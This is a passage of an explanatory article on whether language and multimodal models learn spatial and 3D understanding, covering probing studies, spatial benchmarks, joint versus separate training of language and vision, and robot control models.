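The next thing to check is whether the test resembles the training data. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small multimodal language model, on spatial questions with written reasoning. Two of their four tests came from the same sources as the training questions, and two did not:

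| Test | Same source as training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube-Tiny | Yes | 46.3 | 72.8 |
| SPAR-Bench | Yes | 46.2 | 64.9 |
| ViewSpatial | No | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| BLINK | No | 68.3 | 68.8 |

The last two rows suggest that the model had mostly learned to answer the kinds of question in the first two, although the first two alone would suggest that it had learned to reason about space. Outsiders usually can't check this for commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. MindCube has been public since June 2025, so some of the rise in scores on it may come from training on similar material.

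The final check is whether the model could use tools. Fu and colleagues compared their system with an agent, also built on Qwen3.5-4B, that calls 3D reconstruction software. The agent scored 57.0% on MindCube-Tiny, 11 points more than the model alone, but took almost two minutes per question. The higher score is useful to someone who only needs the answer, but it is weak evidence of what the network itself has learned, since the software does the geometry.

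### What low and high scores leave open

Some low scores have nothing to do with space. Grok 4 got 19% on SpatialViz in the tests by Cai and colleagues, below the 25% that guessing would give. It tended to write very long answers, and the test cut these off and marked them wrong.

Other low scores come from missing training data. Qwen3.5-4B gained 26 points on MindCube-Tiny with no change to its design, so its first score is poor evidence for a structural gap.

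A high score can be just as misleading. Fu and colleagues trained a small decoder to read 3D positions from the improved model's internal activity. The decoder tried to locate each patch of the first photograph in the room, then did the same for the other photographs using the first camera's coordinates, which is possible only if the model represents how the photographs fit together. Before the spatial training, the decoder recovered 61% of the points in the first photograph and 11% of those in the others. After the training, it still recovered only 14% of the points in the other photographs, although the model's accuracy had risen from 46% to 73%. On 274 questions about how the camera had moved between two pictures, the trained model was right 53% of the time, and every mistake put the second camera on the wrong side, as in a mirror.

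Fu and colleagues then gave the model a few extra tokens and trained it to use them to store the 3D position of every patch and the pose of every camera. The decoder now recovered 65% of the points in the other photographs, and accuracy on the camera questions rose to 96%. After further training, the model reached 88.0% on MindCube-Tiny and 54.3% on ViewSpatial, where its score was close to GPT-6 Astra's. It kept most of this improvement even without the extra tokens, so the training had changed the rest of the network too.

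This result supports part of Li's argument, because the model could not fit its views together after training on questions and written answers, and training on geometry largely fixed that. But the model that learned the geometry was still a language model processing a sequence of tokens. It had failed earlier because its training objective did not require it to learn where things are, and the new objective did.

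## What models learn about space from text alone

Fu and colleagues used a decoder to look for 3D positions in the internal activity of a multimodal language model. Other researchers have applied the same method to networks that were never given images. If text had no spatial structure, they should have found no positions in those networks.

### A board recovered from a list of moves

An early test used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid and flip any discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as A4 and H6. Each move was a token with a random starting vector, so the network started with no information about the grid. Othello-GPT learned to predict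 legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT using probes, which are small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game, recorded the 512 numbers in its vector for the latest move, and trained a probe to predict from them whether a given square was empty, black or white. On positions it had not seen, a linear probe, which can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got over 25% wrong on a copy of the network with random weights, so Othello-GPT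 must have learned to represent the board during training.

A probe shows that information is present but not whether the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the network's vectors until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its computation. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board.

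A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe works after all if it classifies discs as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

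Vafa and colleagues found that such boards can be incomplete. The essay in The Gradient adds that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas there is no reason to think a description determines the physical world. Othello-GPT therefore shows that a network can build a two-dimensional layout from a one-dimensional sequence if the sequence contains the layout.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

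Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for real geography in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of places through the models and recorded the vector for the last token of each name. In the largest model, this vector has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe estimated the latitude as

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂

where the *a*s are the numbers in the vector and the *w*s are the probe's weights. A second set of weights gave the longitude. The researchers chose the weights that minimised the squared error on the training places plus a penalty for large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

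The table gives results for places that were not used to train the probes. An R² of 0 means a probe does no better than always guessing the average position. For each place, the ranking error is the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to its true position than its own estimate was. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Map | Places | R² | Ranking error | Ranking error, whole region left out |
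|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 26.2% | 43.3% |

For the world map, the typical error was about 30% of the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.911) ≈ 0.30), and for New York it was about 80%.

If a model knew only which country each place is in, a probe could still score well by giving every French town the latitude of central France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, state or borough left out (last column). The errors rose but stayed below 50%. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position, which the researchers call weak evidence that the model itself has learned a map.

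The map is worst for New York, where many of the entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects. One would expect this of a map assembled from written facts, since thousands of sentences imply that Lyon is south-east of Paris but none gives the position of the cup on a particular table.

A model has to work out the layout of a new scene from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues trained probes on descriptions of object positions and found that models encode the positions linearly. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports weaker results. Its best probes reached an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40, different spatial tasks shared few features, and the features had little influence on the models' decisions.

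*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) may help to explain this. The researchers gave models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and replaced the vector for Beth with one for Eve from another family. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so they had represented the family's structure separately from the names. But the models mostly stored links between pairs of people and combined them to answer questions, instead of placing everyone in a shared coordinate system. The tasks covered family trees, orderings and similar relations, not rooms. If models handle rooms in the same way, each question about a kitchen requires a new chain of steps, such as from cup to lamp to chair, with a chance of error at every step.

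### Which text prepares a model for images

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, investigated where such knowledge comes from by controlling the models' training data. They trained language models on text alone, then gave each model an image encoder, trained it on a fairly small set of images with captions and questions, and tested it on 16 visual benchmarks. Since the image training was the same, differences in the scores came from the text. The project took more than 100 experiments and 500,000 GPU hours. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens of text.

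Sixteen of the models each learned from a single kind of text. The best models scored above 42% on a group of tests that includes counting, 3D understanding and visual puzzles. Some of these models had learned from text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food, while others had learned from code, mathematics or academic papers, which contain hardly any.

The researchers then varied the mixture. A little visual text, meaning text about visible things, was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Reasoning text, meaning code, mathematics and science, kept improving the scores until it made up about 75% of the total. The best average across all the benchmarks was 32.7%, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. A mixture with 50% reasoning text and 5% visual text scored 30.7%.

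Han and colleagues distinguish perception, such as reading a label or noticing a small object, from reasoning about what the picture shows. Across 105 models, the correlation was 0.37 between scores on the two perception-heavy groups of tests and 0.33 between scores on the two reasoning-heavy groups. Perception and reasoning scores were almost uncorrelated with each other. These correlations are modest, but a second experiment supports the distinction. Adding reasoning text improved reasoning scores in nearly the same way with three different image encoders, while perception scores followed no common pattern. Removing perception examples from the image training also hurt perception the most. Models apparently learn to draw conclusions about a picture from text, while how well they see it depends largely on the encoder and the training images.

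The gains were small at a larger scale. Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on more reasoning text averaged 38.6% on the visual tests, compared with 37.3% for the other. On the group of tests that includes 3D understanding, it led by only 46.6% to 46.3%. Every model trained on images before the tests, so the study shows that text makes visual skills easier to acquire, but not that text alone produces them. The study covered only still images, so it provides no evidence about motion.

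### Rooms and rotations described in words

Several recent tests describe scenes in words, without images. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, SiT-Bench, which has 3,892 questions of 17 kinds about streets, rooms, floor plans and robot tasks. People averaged 74.4% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, while guessing would score 27.3%. Gemini was also trained on images, so the two text-only models in the table are better evidence of what models can learn from text.

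| Task | Guessing | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 with written reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a path | 25 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| Working out how something moved | 50 | 57.2 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Comparing depths and distances | 25 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 77.7 |
| Tracking fine changes | about 25 | 43.6 | 55.1 | 72.1 |
| Mental rotation | 25 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 68.0 |
| Predicting the view after a move outdoors | about 12.5 | 26.3 | 12.0 | 64.7 |
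| Turning a description into a map | – | 1.8 | 0.3 | 26.8 |

Text-only models can plan a path almost as well as people, and one matched people at working out movement. They are much worse at mental rotation, tracking and predicting a new view. The benchmark also leaves out questions that require absolute measurements, and vision models wrote many of the descriptions, so another system had already interpreted the visual input.

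Guo and colleagues found that models with image training usually beat the text-only models they were built on, even though the test contains no images. The image-trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. They conclude that images give a language model a better spatial vocabulary. But when both models wrote out their reasoning, they scored 45.7% and 45.0%. The text-only model seems to have learned most of the same information but needed more steps to use it.

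Models are most consistently weak at changing viewpoint. *SpatialText* (2026) found that models could retrieve stated facts and reason with fixed directions such as north, but failed when they had to take the viewpoint of someone in the scene. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) described 100 simulated homes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple stated facts but about 23% on questions about viewpoint and direction.

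People who received the same written descriptions scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, which Pan and colleagues attribute to limited working memory. This was only a pilot, and a score of zero suggests that the questions were very hard. Still, these people could presumably find their way around a real home, so failing the written test is poor evidence that a model has no grasp of space. DeepSeek's viewpoint score rose by 32 points when it was told to write out its reasoning, which also fits the working-memory explanation, but the same instruction lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16 points.

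In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested mental imagery with a task from psychology. In one item, the subject has to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. On 60 such items, mostly new, 100 people averaged 2.85 out of 5, while GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. Letting OpenAI's o3 model draw each step lowered its score from 3.13 to 2.77. Working in words was therefore no handicap, but these models had all trained on images. Qwen 3, a text-only model, scored 1.58, the lowest of all, and a version also trained on images did not do significantly better.

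### Whether words and pictures lead to the same representation

One explanation for these abilities is that text and images both reflect the same world, so a good enough model of either will end up representing that world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed this explanation, reported that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

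The usual test starts with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, a program finds the ten other pictures with the most similar vectors in a vision model. It does the same for the picture's caption in a language model, then counts how many of the ten match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an average overlap of 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance.

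Koepke and colleagues then repeated the search among 15 million pictures, and the overlap fell to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Of those details, pose matters most for spatial intelligence. They also cite earlier work that found weaker alignment between language models and encoders of pure 3D shapes.

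Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, higher reasoning scores no longer came with greater similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to poor captions. With detailed human-written captions, alignment with vision models still rose with a language model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66), but not with its skill at arithmetic problems. The overlap between language and vision models reached just over 30%, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

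*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it changed a model's output instead of only comparing vectors. Murphy and Brostow found the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, and converted it to the coordinates of a multimodal model using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to the image tokens of a photograph of a dog, the multimodal model answered "elephant". The method also worked with image classifiers that had never trained on text, so joint training on images and captions can't be the whole explanation. However, the experiment transferred only an object's identity, not its size, position or pose.

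### A compressed record of experience

Koepke and colleagues cite the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text may make other kinds of data redundant because language already contains the part of the world that matters to people. On this view, text is a compressed record of what billions of people have seen and done, such as walking through cities and arranging furniture, and a language model learns from that record.

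Johnson replies with the founders' argument that describing the world in words loses information. The maps in Llama 2 fit both views, since they are good for cities that people often write about but poor for individual buildings in New York.

Koepke and colleagues tried adding detail with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved at first, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail could still explain the difference if the longer captions left out what the vision models use. Alternatively, language models may organise the same details by something other than appearance, which is closer to Li's claim of a difference in kind than to Johnson's point about loss.

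The evidence shows that text has spatial structure and that a network can learn a layout by predicting a one-dimensional sequence. Ordinary text may still be a poor source of exact geometry. Text-only models are weakest at predicting how a scene looks from another viewpoint, a task for which camera images supply an exact rule and prose supplies almost none. Success at a spatial task also doesn't prove that a model has learned the underlying geometry, since the orbit model predicted planets' paths without learning Newton's law. A model could likewise plan a path through a described house from the connections between rooms, without representing how far apart the walls are.

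## Whether to train language and vision together or apart

A model that needs exact geometry must learn most of it from images, video or 3D data. Engineers can train an existing multimodal language model on more spatial examples, attach a component already trained on geometry, give the model a way to read and write 3D scenes, or train one network on text and visual data together from the start. They can also build a separate spatial model, and the best reason to do so would be Fei-Fei Li's claim of a difference in kind.

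### What would count as two paths

If language and space needed separate models, training them together should measurably hurt performance. One sign would be interference, where learning from video makes a network worse at language. Suppose one network trains on 500 billion tokens of text, and another trains on the same text plus 500 billion tokens of video. If the second network has a higher average loss on new text, the video has interfered with its language learning. Equal losses would show only that the video did no harm, since the second network received twice as much training in total.

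Another sign would be a lack of transfer, meaning that a network trained on language learns 3D scenes no faster than one that starts from random weights. A separate spatial model would then lose nothing by training without text.

The two kinds of data could also scale differently. Extra computing power can go toward a larger network or more training data, and the best split may not be the same for language and vision. If so, no single network size would suit both.

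Each of these signs can depend on a model's size and design. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) describes earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that mixing two kinds of data helps more than it hurts only when the network and its training data are large enough, a threshold called the "competition barrier". A result from a small model could therefore be the opposite of what a larger one would show.

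*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* also cites a study by Shukor and colleagues of 457 image-and-text models. In that study, architecture made little difference at large sizes, but small models did better when they processed images and text together from the first layer.

### More spatial data, same model

The simplest option is to keep a model's design unchanged and train the model on more spatial questions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, did this at the Chinese company SenseTime with about 8.5 million questions. Nearly half came from existing datasets, and the researchers generated the other 4.5 million from 3D scans and multi-camera recordings, emphasizing changes of viewpoint, which earlier datasets had neglected. In a typical question, the model must say where the tap is relative to someone standing at the stove and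 facing the power socket.

The best of the resulting SenseNova-SI models started from InternVL3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its average on eight spatial benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 61.5, compared with 58.8 for GPT-5 and 63.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The supplement to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* gives the scores after each million examples:

| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MindCube-Tiny | MMSI-Bench |
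|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 |
| 3 million | 64.4 | 81.1 | 41.9 |
| 5 million | 65.9 | 81.7 | 40.8 |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 85.6 | 43.3 |
| People | 79.2 | 94.5 | 97.2 |

The first 3 million examples produced 84% to 91% of the total gain on each test. MMSI-Bench, whose questions researchers wrote by hand, shows the largest remaining gap. It is probably also the best guide to general skill, because the training data included MindCube's own training questions and the VSI-590K dataset. Training on VSI-590K alone raised the VSI-Bench score to 64.0 but lowered the MindCube score to 26.7, which is worse than guessing. Cai and colleagues think more data alone is unlikely to bring models to human level.

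They also checked how much a model could learn from the wording of the questions. With about a tenth of the data and no pictures, the score on the debiased version of VSI-Bench rose from 38.5 to 42.4. With the pictures, it rose to 53.8, so about three quarters of that gain depended on them.

The effect on other abilities was mixed. InternVL3's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose from 81.7 to 84.9, but its score on the university-level questions of MMMU fell from 55.6 to 49.4. Its error rate on questions about scanned documents nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.1%. The same training lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores less, from 60.9 to 57.6 on MMMU and by almost nothing on documents. This interference may not be specific to language and space, since spatial skills also interfered with each other. Training on relations such as "higher" and "nearer" lowered scores on changes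 of viewpoint by 19%.

### Attaching a geometry encoder

Most multimodal language models use an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, which often captures little geometry. *Spatial-MLLM* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second encoder taken from the 3D reconstruction network VGGT. A small connector merges the two encoders' outputs into one set of visual tokens. The researchers froze both encoders and trained the connector and the language model on roughly 120,000 questions about scanned rooms. They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and a better way of choosing video frames.

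| Version | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the original model | 30.6 |
| Trained on the spatial questions | 44.9 |
| The same, with the geometry encoder | 46.1 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 47.1 |
| The same, with better frame selection | 48.4 |

Training on the questions added 14.3 points, and the encoder added 1.2, nearly all of it on questions with numerical answers. The encoder also helps with frame selection by estimating what each of 128 frames shows, so that a program can pick the 16 that cover most of the room. Even with that included, the encoder contributed at most 2.5 points. A version of the question-trained model with a slightly different loss scored only 40.0, so a detail of the training code mattered more than the encoder did. The comparison is better evidence for Wu and colleagues' data than for their architecture, which they say it validates.

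Other teams have had larger gains from the same geometry network. In *Spa3R* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50.9 on VSI-Bench without geometry features, 55.1 with VGGT's features and 58.6 with a separately trained spatial representation. *G²VLM* (2025) reports that the design best at reconstructing geometry was also best at spatial reasoning.

A model may also ignore the geometry it receives. In *GeoReader*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took a released model that had learned to produce geometric vectors before answering, and found that setting those vectors to zero hardly changed its accuracy on MindCube-Tiny. Their own method first trains a small network, the Reader, to turn each picture's camera pose and depth map into vectors. A frozen language model has to use these vectors to write descriptions, for example of how many metres the camera moved to the right. The Reader therefore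 learns to present geometry in a form that the language model can already interpret. The researchers then train the language model to answer spatial questions.

In a test with exact poses and depths, the model scored 54.7% without the description stage and 89.2% with it. Removing the geometry from the finished model lowered its score to 77.2%, and assigning the camera poses to the wrong pictures lowered it to 63.1%, so this model did use the geometry. Compared with ordinary training on the same questions, the geometry helped mainly with measurements and camera movement.

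Geometry can also reach a language model as text. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave four small models a scene's geometry written as code. With the code and no video frames, their accuracy on absolute distances rose from 34–43% to 65–67%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell, so the overall average barely moved, but three of the four models did best with code and frames together. On distances, at least, the models had lacked the measurements and could read them well enough from a one-dimensional string, although another system still had to make them.

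### Turning scenes into tokens

In *Aligning Text, Images and 3D Structure Token-by-Token*, Sahoo, Tibrewal and Gkioxari (2026) trained a language model to read and write 3D scenes. Their model, Kyvo, starts from a text-only Llama model with a billion parameters. It represents a scene as a list of objects with their shapes, positions and orientations, and can write this list from a picture or draw a picture from the list.

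The shapes need heavy compression. A detailed object starts as roughly 20,000 occupied cells in a 3D grid, each with eight numbers. Kyvo's tokeniser, a separate network, compresses the grid to 8 × 8 × 8 cells and replaces the contents of each cell with one of 8,192 learned patterns. Each object then takes 512 tokens, about 40 times fewer than the original number of occupied cells. To get accurate shapes, the researchers had to train the tokeniser on how the rebuilt object looked from many angles, as well as on the grid values.

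The choice of units for positions mattered even more. Kyvo divides each coordinate into bins and gives each bin a token. The score for its object lists is the number of correct objects divided by the total of correct, missed and invented ones. On simple scenes of blocks and balls, bins 0.05 units wide gave 0.92. Bins ten times wider gave 0.24 because they blurred the positions, and bins ten times narrower gave 0.57 because each one appeared in too few examples. Adding a wave pattern that made neighbouring bins similar kept training from failing when data were scarce. The same lack of order among bins had hurt the orbit-predicting transformer.

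Flattening pictures into a sequence and drawing them token by token caused a different problem. Kyvo began in the top left corner, where more than a quarter of the training pictures had the same token for grey background. A wrong first token could then spoil the whole picture. Starting from the centre and giving the first five tokens ten times the usual weight in the loss solved this, although neither change helped by itself.

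Sahoo and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights. It scored 0.63 at recognising objects, compared with 0.92 for the version that started from Llama's language-trained weights. This is direct evidence of transfer from text to 3D, though the Llama weights had also received far more training overall, and long training on another kind of sequence might have helped too. On real photographs, Kyvo beat a specialised 3D detector on one dataset (0.48 to 0.40) and roughly matched it on a harder one (0.21 to 0.22). The researchers name the shortage of 3D data as a key obstacle to handling unfamiliar kinds of scene.

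Learning to generate 3D objects may also help a model understand them. *CG-MLLM* (2026) describes a model that uses one transformer for text and another for blocks of 3D data, with attention shared between them. Training the model to generate 3D objects improved its understanding of 3D structure in ordinary pictures.

### Training on everything from the start

Models that inherit a finished language model can't show what joint training contributes. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, therefore trained transformers from random weights at Meta and New York University, with LeCun among the senior authors. The networks predict the next token of text and generate images by diffusion, with the combined loss

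L = L_text + 3 · L_image

Text and image tokens exchange information through shared attention layers but pass through separate small networks between those layers. The researchers compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data.

The model trained on text and video predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model, and the one trained on text and captioned images did worst. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the interference to the captions, because captions are an unusual kind of writing and the least typical ones interfered most. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) similarly found that training on documents that mix pictures and text scaled much like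 further training on text, whereas training on captions showed almost no transfer.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a later study from Meta, found that language data helped vision more than the reverse. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of text to a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data raised scores on every group of visual tests, including the group that covers spatial understanding and 3D perception. Language scores fell slightly when captioned images were added to a fixed amount of text. Training on all the data together from the start also worked better than adding images later, when models tended to rely on what they had learned from language and neglect the images.

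By default, neither study trained its models entirely from scratch. Both used SigLIP 2, a frozen image encoder that had already learned from pictures with text, so language had already influenced the visual side. Tong and colleagues also tried raw pixels and found that text prediction was at least as good, but the generated images were worse.

### Different needs for data and parameters

Tong and colleagues then measured how the best network size N and amount of data D grow with the computing budget C:

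language: N ∝ C^0.47, D ∝ C^0.53
vision: N ∝ C^0.37, D ∝ C^0.63

With ten times the computing power, the best language model would have about 3 times as many parameters and train on 3.4 times as much data, while the best vision model would have 2.3 times as many parameters and train on 4.3 times as much data. This difference compounds as models grow. If a network grows from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion, the amount of visual data it needs relative to text grows 51-fold, although this extrapolates far beyond the models the researchers trained.

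This is the study's strongest evidence for two paths, but changing the architecture weakened it. A mixture-of-experts network sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. It can therefore hold many parameters for language without using them all on every image. In such networks, the exponents for data were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, which halved the gap between the two. The division of experts was not fixed in advance, and training assigned more of them to text than to images. The networks also used largely the same experts to understand images as to generate them.

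Sharing a network with vision did little harm to language modelling. At the largest budget, the joint mixture-of-experts model had a perplexity of 12.3 on web text, compared with 12.0 for a text-only model of the same kind. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. With ordinary networks, the joint model did slightly better than the text-only one, at 13.3 compared with 13.6.

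### Whether world prediction emerges

To find out whether such a network could also become a world model, Tong and colleagues trained it to generate the next view from a robot's camera, given four frames and a movement written as text. They tested it by using it to plan movements. A program proposed many series of movements, the network predicted the views each would produce, and the program looked for the series whose final view best matched a picture of the goal.

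A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of general video planned more accurately than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Adding captioned images or plain text instead of video also helped, though less. In another experiment with 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of the mixture. The model also followed commands it had not seen in training, such as "get out of the shadow!"

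Most of this skill evidently came from general training, which counts against the idea that predicting the world needs a separate model. But the task was fairly narrow. The robot moved through mostly static surroundings without pushing or picking up anything, and the researchers scored its routes, not the geometry of the predicted scenes. The network also learned to generate images throughout, so its objective was far from pure language modelling.

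### Adding 3D data to the mixture

*Bridging 1D, 2D, and 3D with Any-to-Any Multimodal Modeling* (Toskov, Barbany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit 3D data adds anything to pictures. Its model, OmniDiMM, has a billion parameters and learned from 16 kinds of data on a million digital objects, including captions, photograph-like renderings, depth maps, meshes and Gaussian splats. During training, the model receives a small random sample of an object's tokens and predicts another sample. It can therefore turn a caption into a mesh or a depth map into a picture without separate training for each pair.

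With 500 billion training tokens each, the full version of OmniDiMM scored 23.7 decibels at generating new views, and a version without the 3D formats scored 22.9. The full version's squared error was about 17% lower. The 3D formats came from the same objects as the pictures, so the gain came from showing the network the objects' structure more directly. OmniDiMM handles only single objects, requires known camera poses, and is trained on no text except captions, so it can't show what general language training would add.

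### Two readings of the results

People who expect models to gain spatial skill through general multimodal training can cite most of these experiments. SenseNova-SI overtook GPT-5 on the eight-benchmark average without changing its architecture. Language training helped Kyvo with 3D scenes, and training on video did little or no harm to language performance. A network trained mainly on general data needed only a little navigation data to predict a robot's next view. World Labs itself trained Atlas on text, images, video and 3D data together. If the trend continues, a laboratory that builds a separate spatial model will lose the benefits of language training and gain little in return.

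Others can reply that the decisive improvements did not come from text prediction. SenseNova-SI learned from millions of questions whose answers came from 3D scans and measured camera positions. GeoReader got its geometry from a specialised network, and OmniDiMM improved when it received 3D formats. *SpatialStack* (2026) argues that ordinary visual features lack explicit spatial structure, which geometry encoders have to provide. On this view, the multimodal models improved because engineers used the products of a separate research programme, and the models would stop improving if that programme stopped.

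The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether to keep spatial knowledge in a shared network and the other is about what data that knowledge comes from. The joint-training studies strongly support a shared network, since they found little interference, real transfer, and a difference in scaling that shrank with a better design. They don't show that such a network would learn geometry from text and captions, and the gains from spatial data suggest that it would learn geometry poorly from those sources.

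Tong and colleagues measured image quality, answers to questions and navigation, but not how accurately a network recovers depth or camera poses, which matters most for Li's claim. A direct test would train networks of several sizes on the same posed images and 3D data, with and without a large amount of ordinary text, and then compare their geometric errors. If adding text lowered those errors, or left them unchanged without requiring much more computation, there would be no technical reason for a separate model. If it raised them, and the increase was larger in bigger networks even with a mixture-of-experts design, Li's case for a separate path would be much stronger.

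## Which kind of pretraining serves robots better

Robot tasks are judged by physical results, such as whether a gripper closes on a cup's handle, so a model can't succeed by using clues in the wording of a question. World Labs (2026) describes robotics as "where spatial intelligence becomes physical". If language-based models have a serious gap, robot controllers built on them should do worse than controllers built on video or 3D scene models, given the same robot data. Researchers made several such comparisons in 2026, but none kept everything else equal.

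### From a language model to a movement

A vision-language-action model starts from a multimodal language model and learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Google's RT-2 (2023) predicted movements as tokens, the same way it predicted words. It could handle objects and symbols that never appeared in its robot data. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls this the canonical evidence that knowledge from the web can transfer to robot control.

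Newer models usually add a second network to produce the movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. A 4-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 3, processes up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction. A smaller transformer, the action expert, uses the language model's internal activity to produce the next 50 movements, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then predicts 50 more from new images.

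The action expert uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training blends a recorded movement *a* with random noise ε,

xₜ = t · a + (1 − t) · ε

and the network learns to predict the difference a − ε. Suppose the recorded command is 30 degrees and the noise is −10. Halfway through, x is 10 and the correct prediction is 40, and adding half of 40 to 10 recovers the 30. Different noise can lead to a different movement. If the people who recorded the data sometimes reached round the left of a lamp and sometimes round the right, the robot will pick a side instead of averaging the two and hitting the lamp.

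Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It clearly beat the company's earlier models. It also folded shirts with a large two-armed robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts by remote control. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it step by step.

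These results show the design's progress, but not how much language pretraining contributed, because π0.7 also had new kinds of training data. Nor is π0.7 purely language-based, since a separate 14-billion-parameter image generator draws what the cameras should see at the end of the current step, such as an open fridge door with the gripper on its handle. Ai and colleagues found that these pictures improved results on unusual instructions.

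### From a video to a movement

A world action model starts from a video generator, which has learned how scenes change but not which joint movements cause the changes. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, divide the problem into two parts. If *h* is what the robot has observed so far, ℓ the instruction, *o* the future video and *a* the movements, then

p(o, a | h, ℓ) = p(o | h, ℓ) · p(a | o, h)

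The first factor predicts a video of the robot doing the task, and the second infers the movements that would produce that video. Pretraining already covers much of the first, so the robot data is needed mainly for the second.

Their model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and learns both factors in one network. It generates 1.6 seconds of video together with 48 movements. Once the robot has made the movements, the system replaces the generated frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors don't accumulate as they do in long generated videos. Each prediction originally took 5.7 seconds, far too slow for a robot to react to a cup that starts to slip. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, on two data-centre chips. Some language-based controllers make more than 20 a second on consumer graphics cards.

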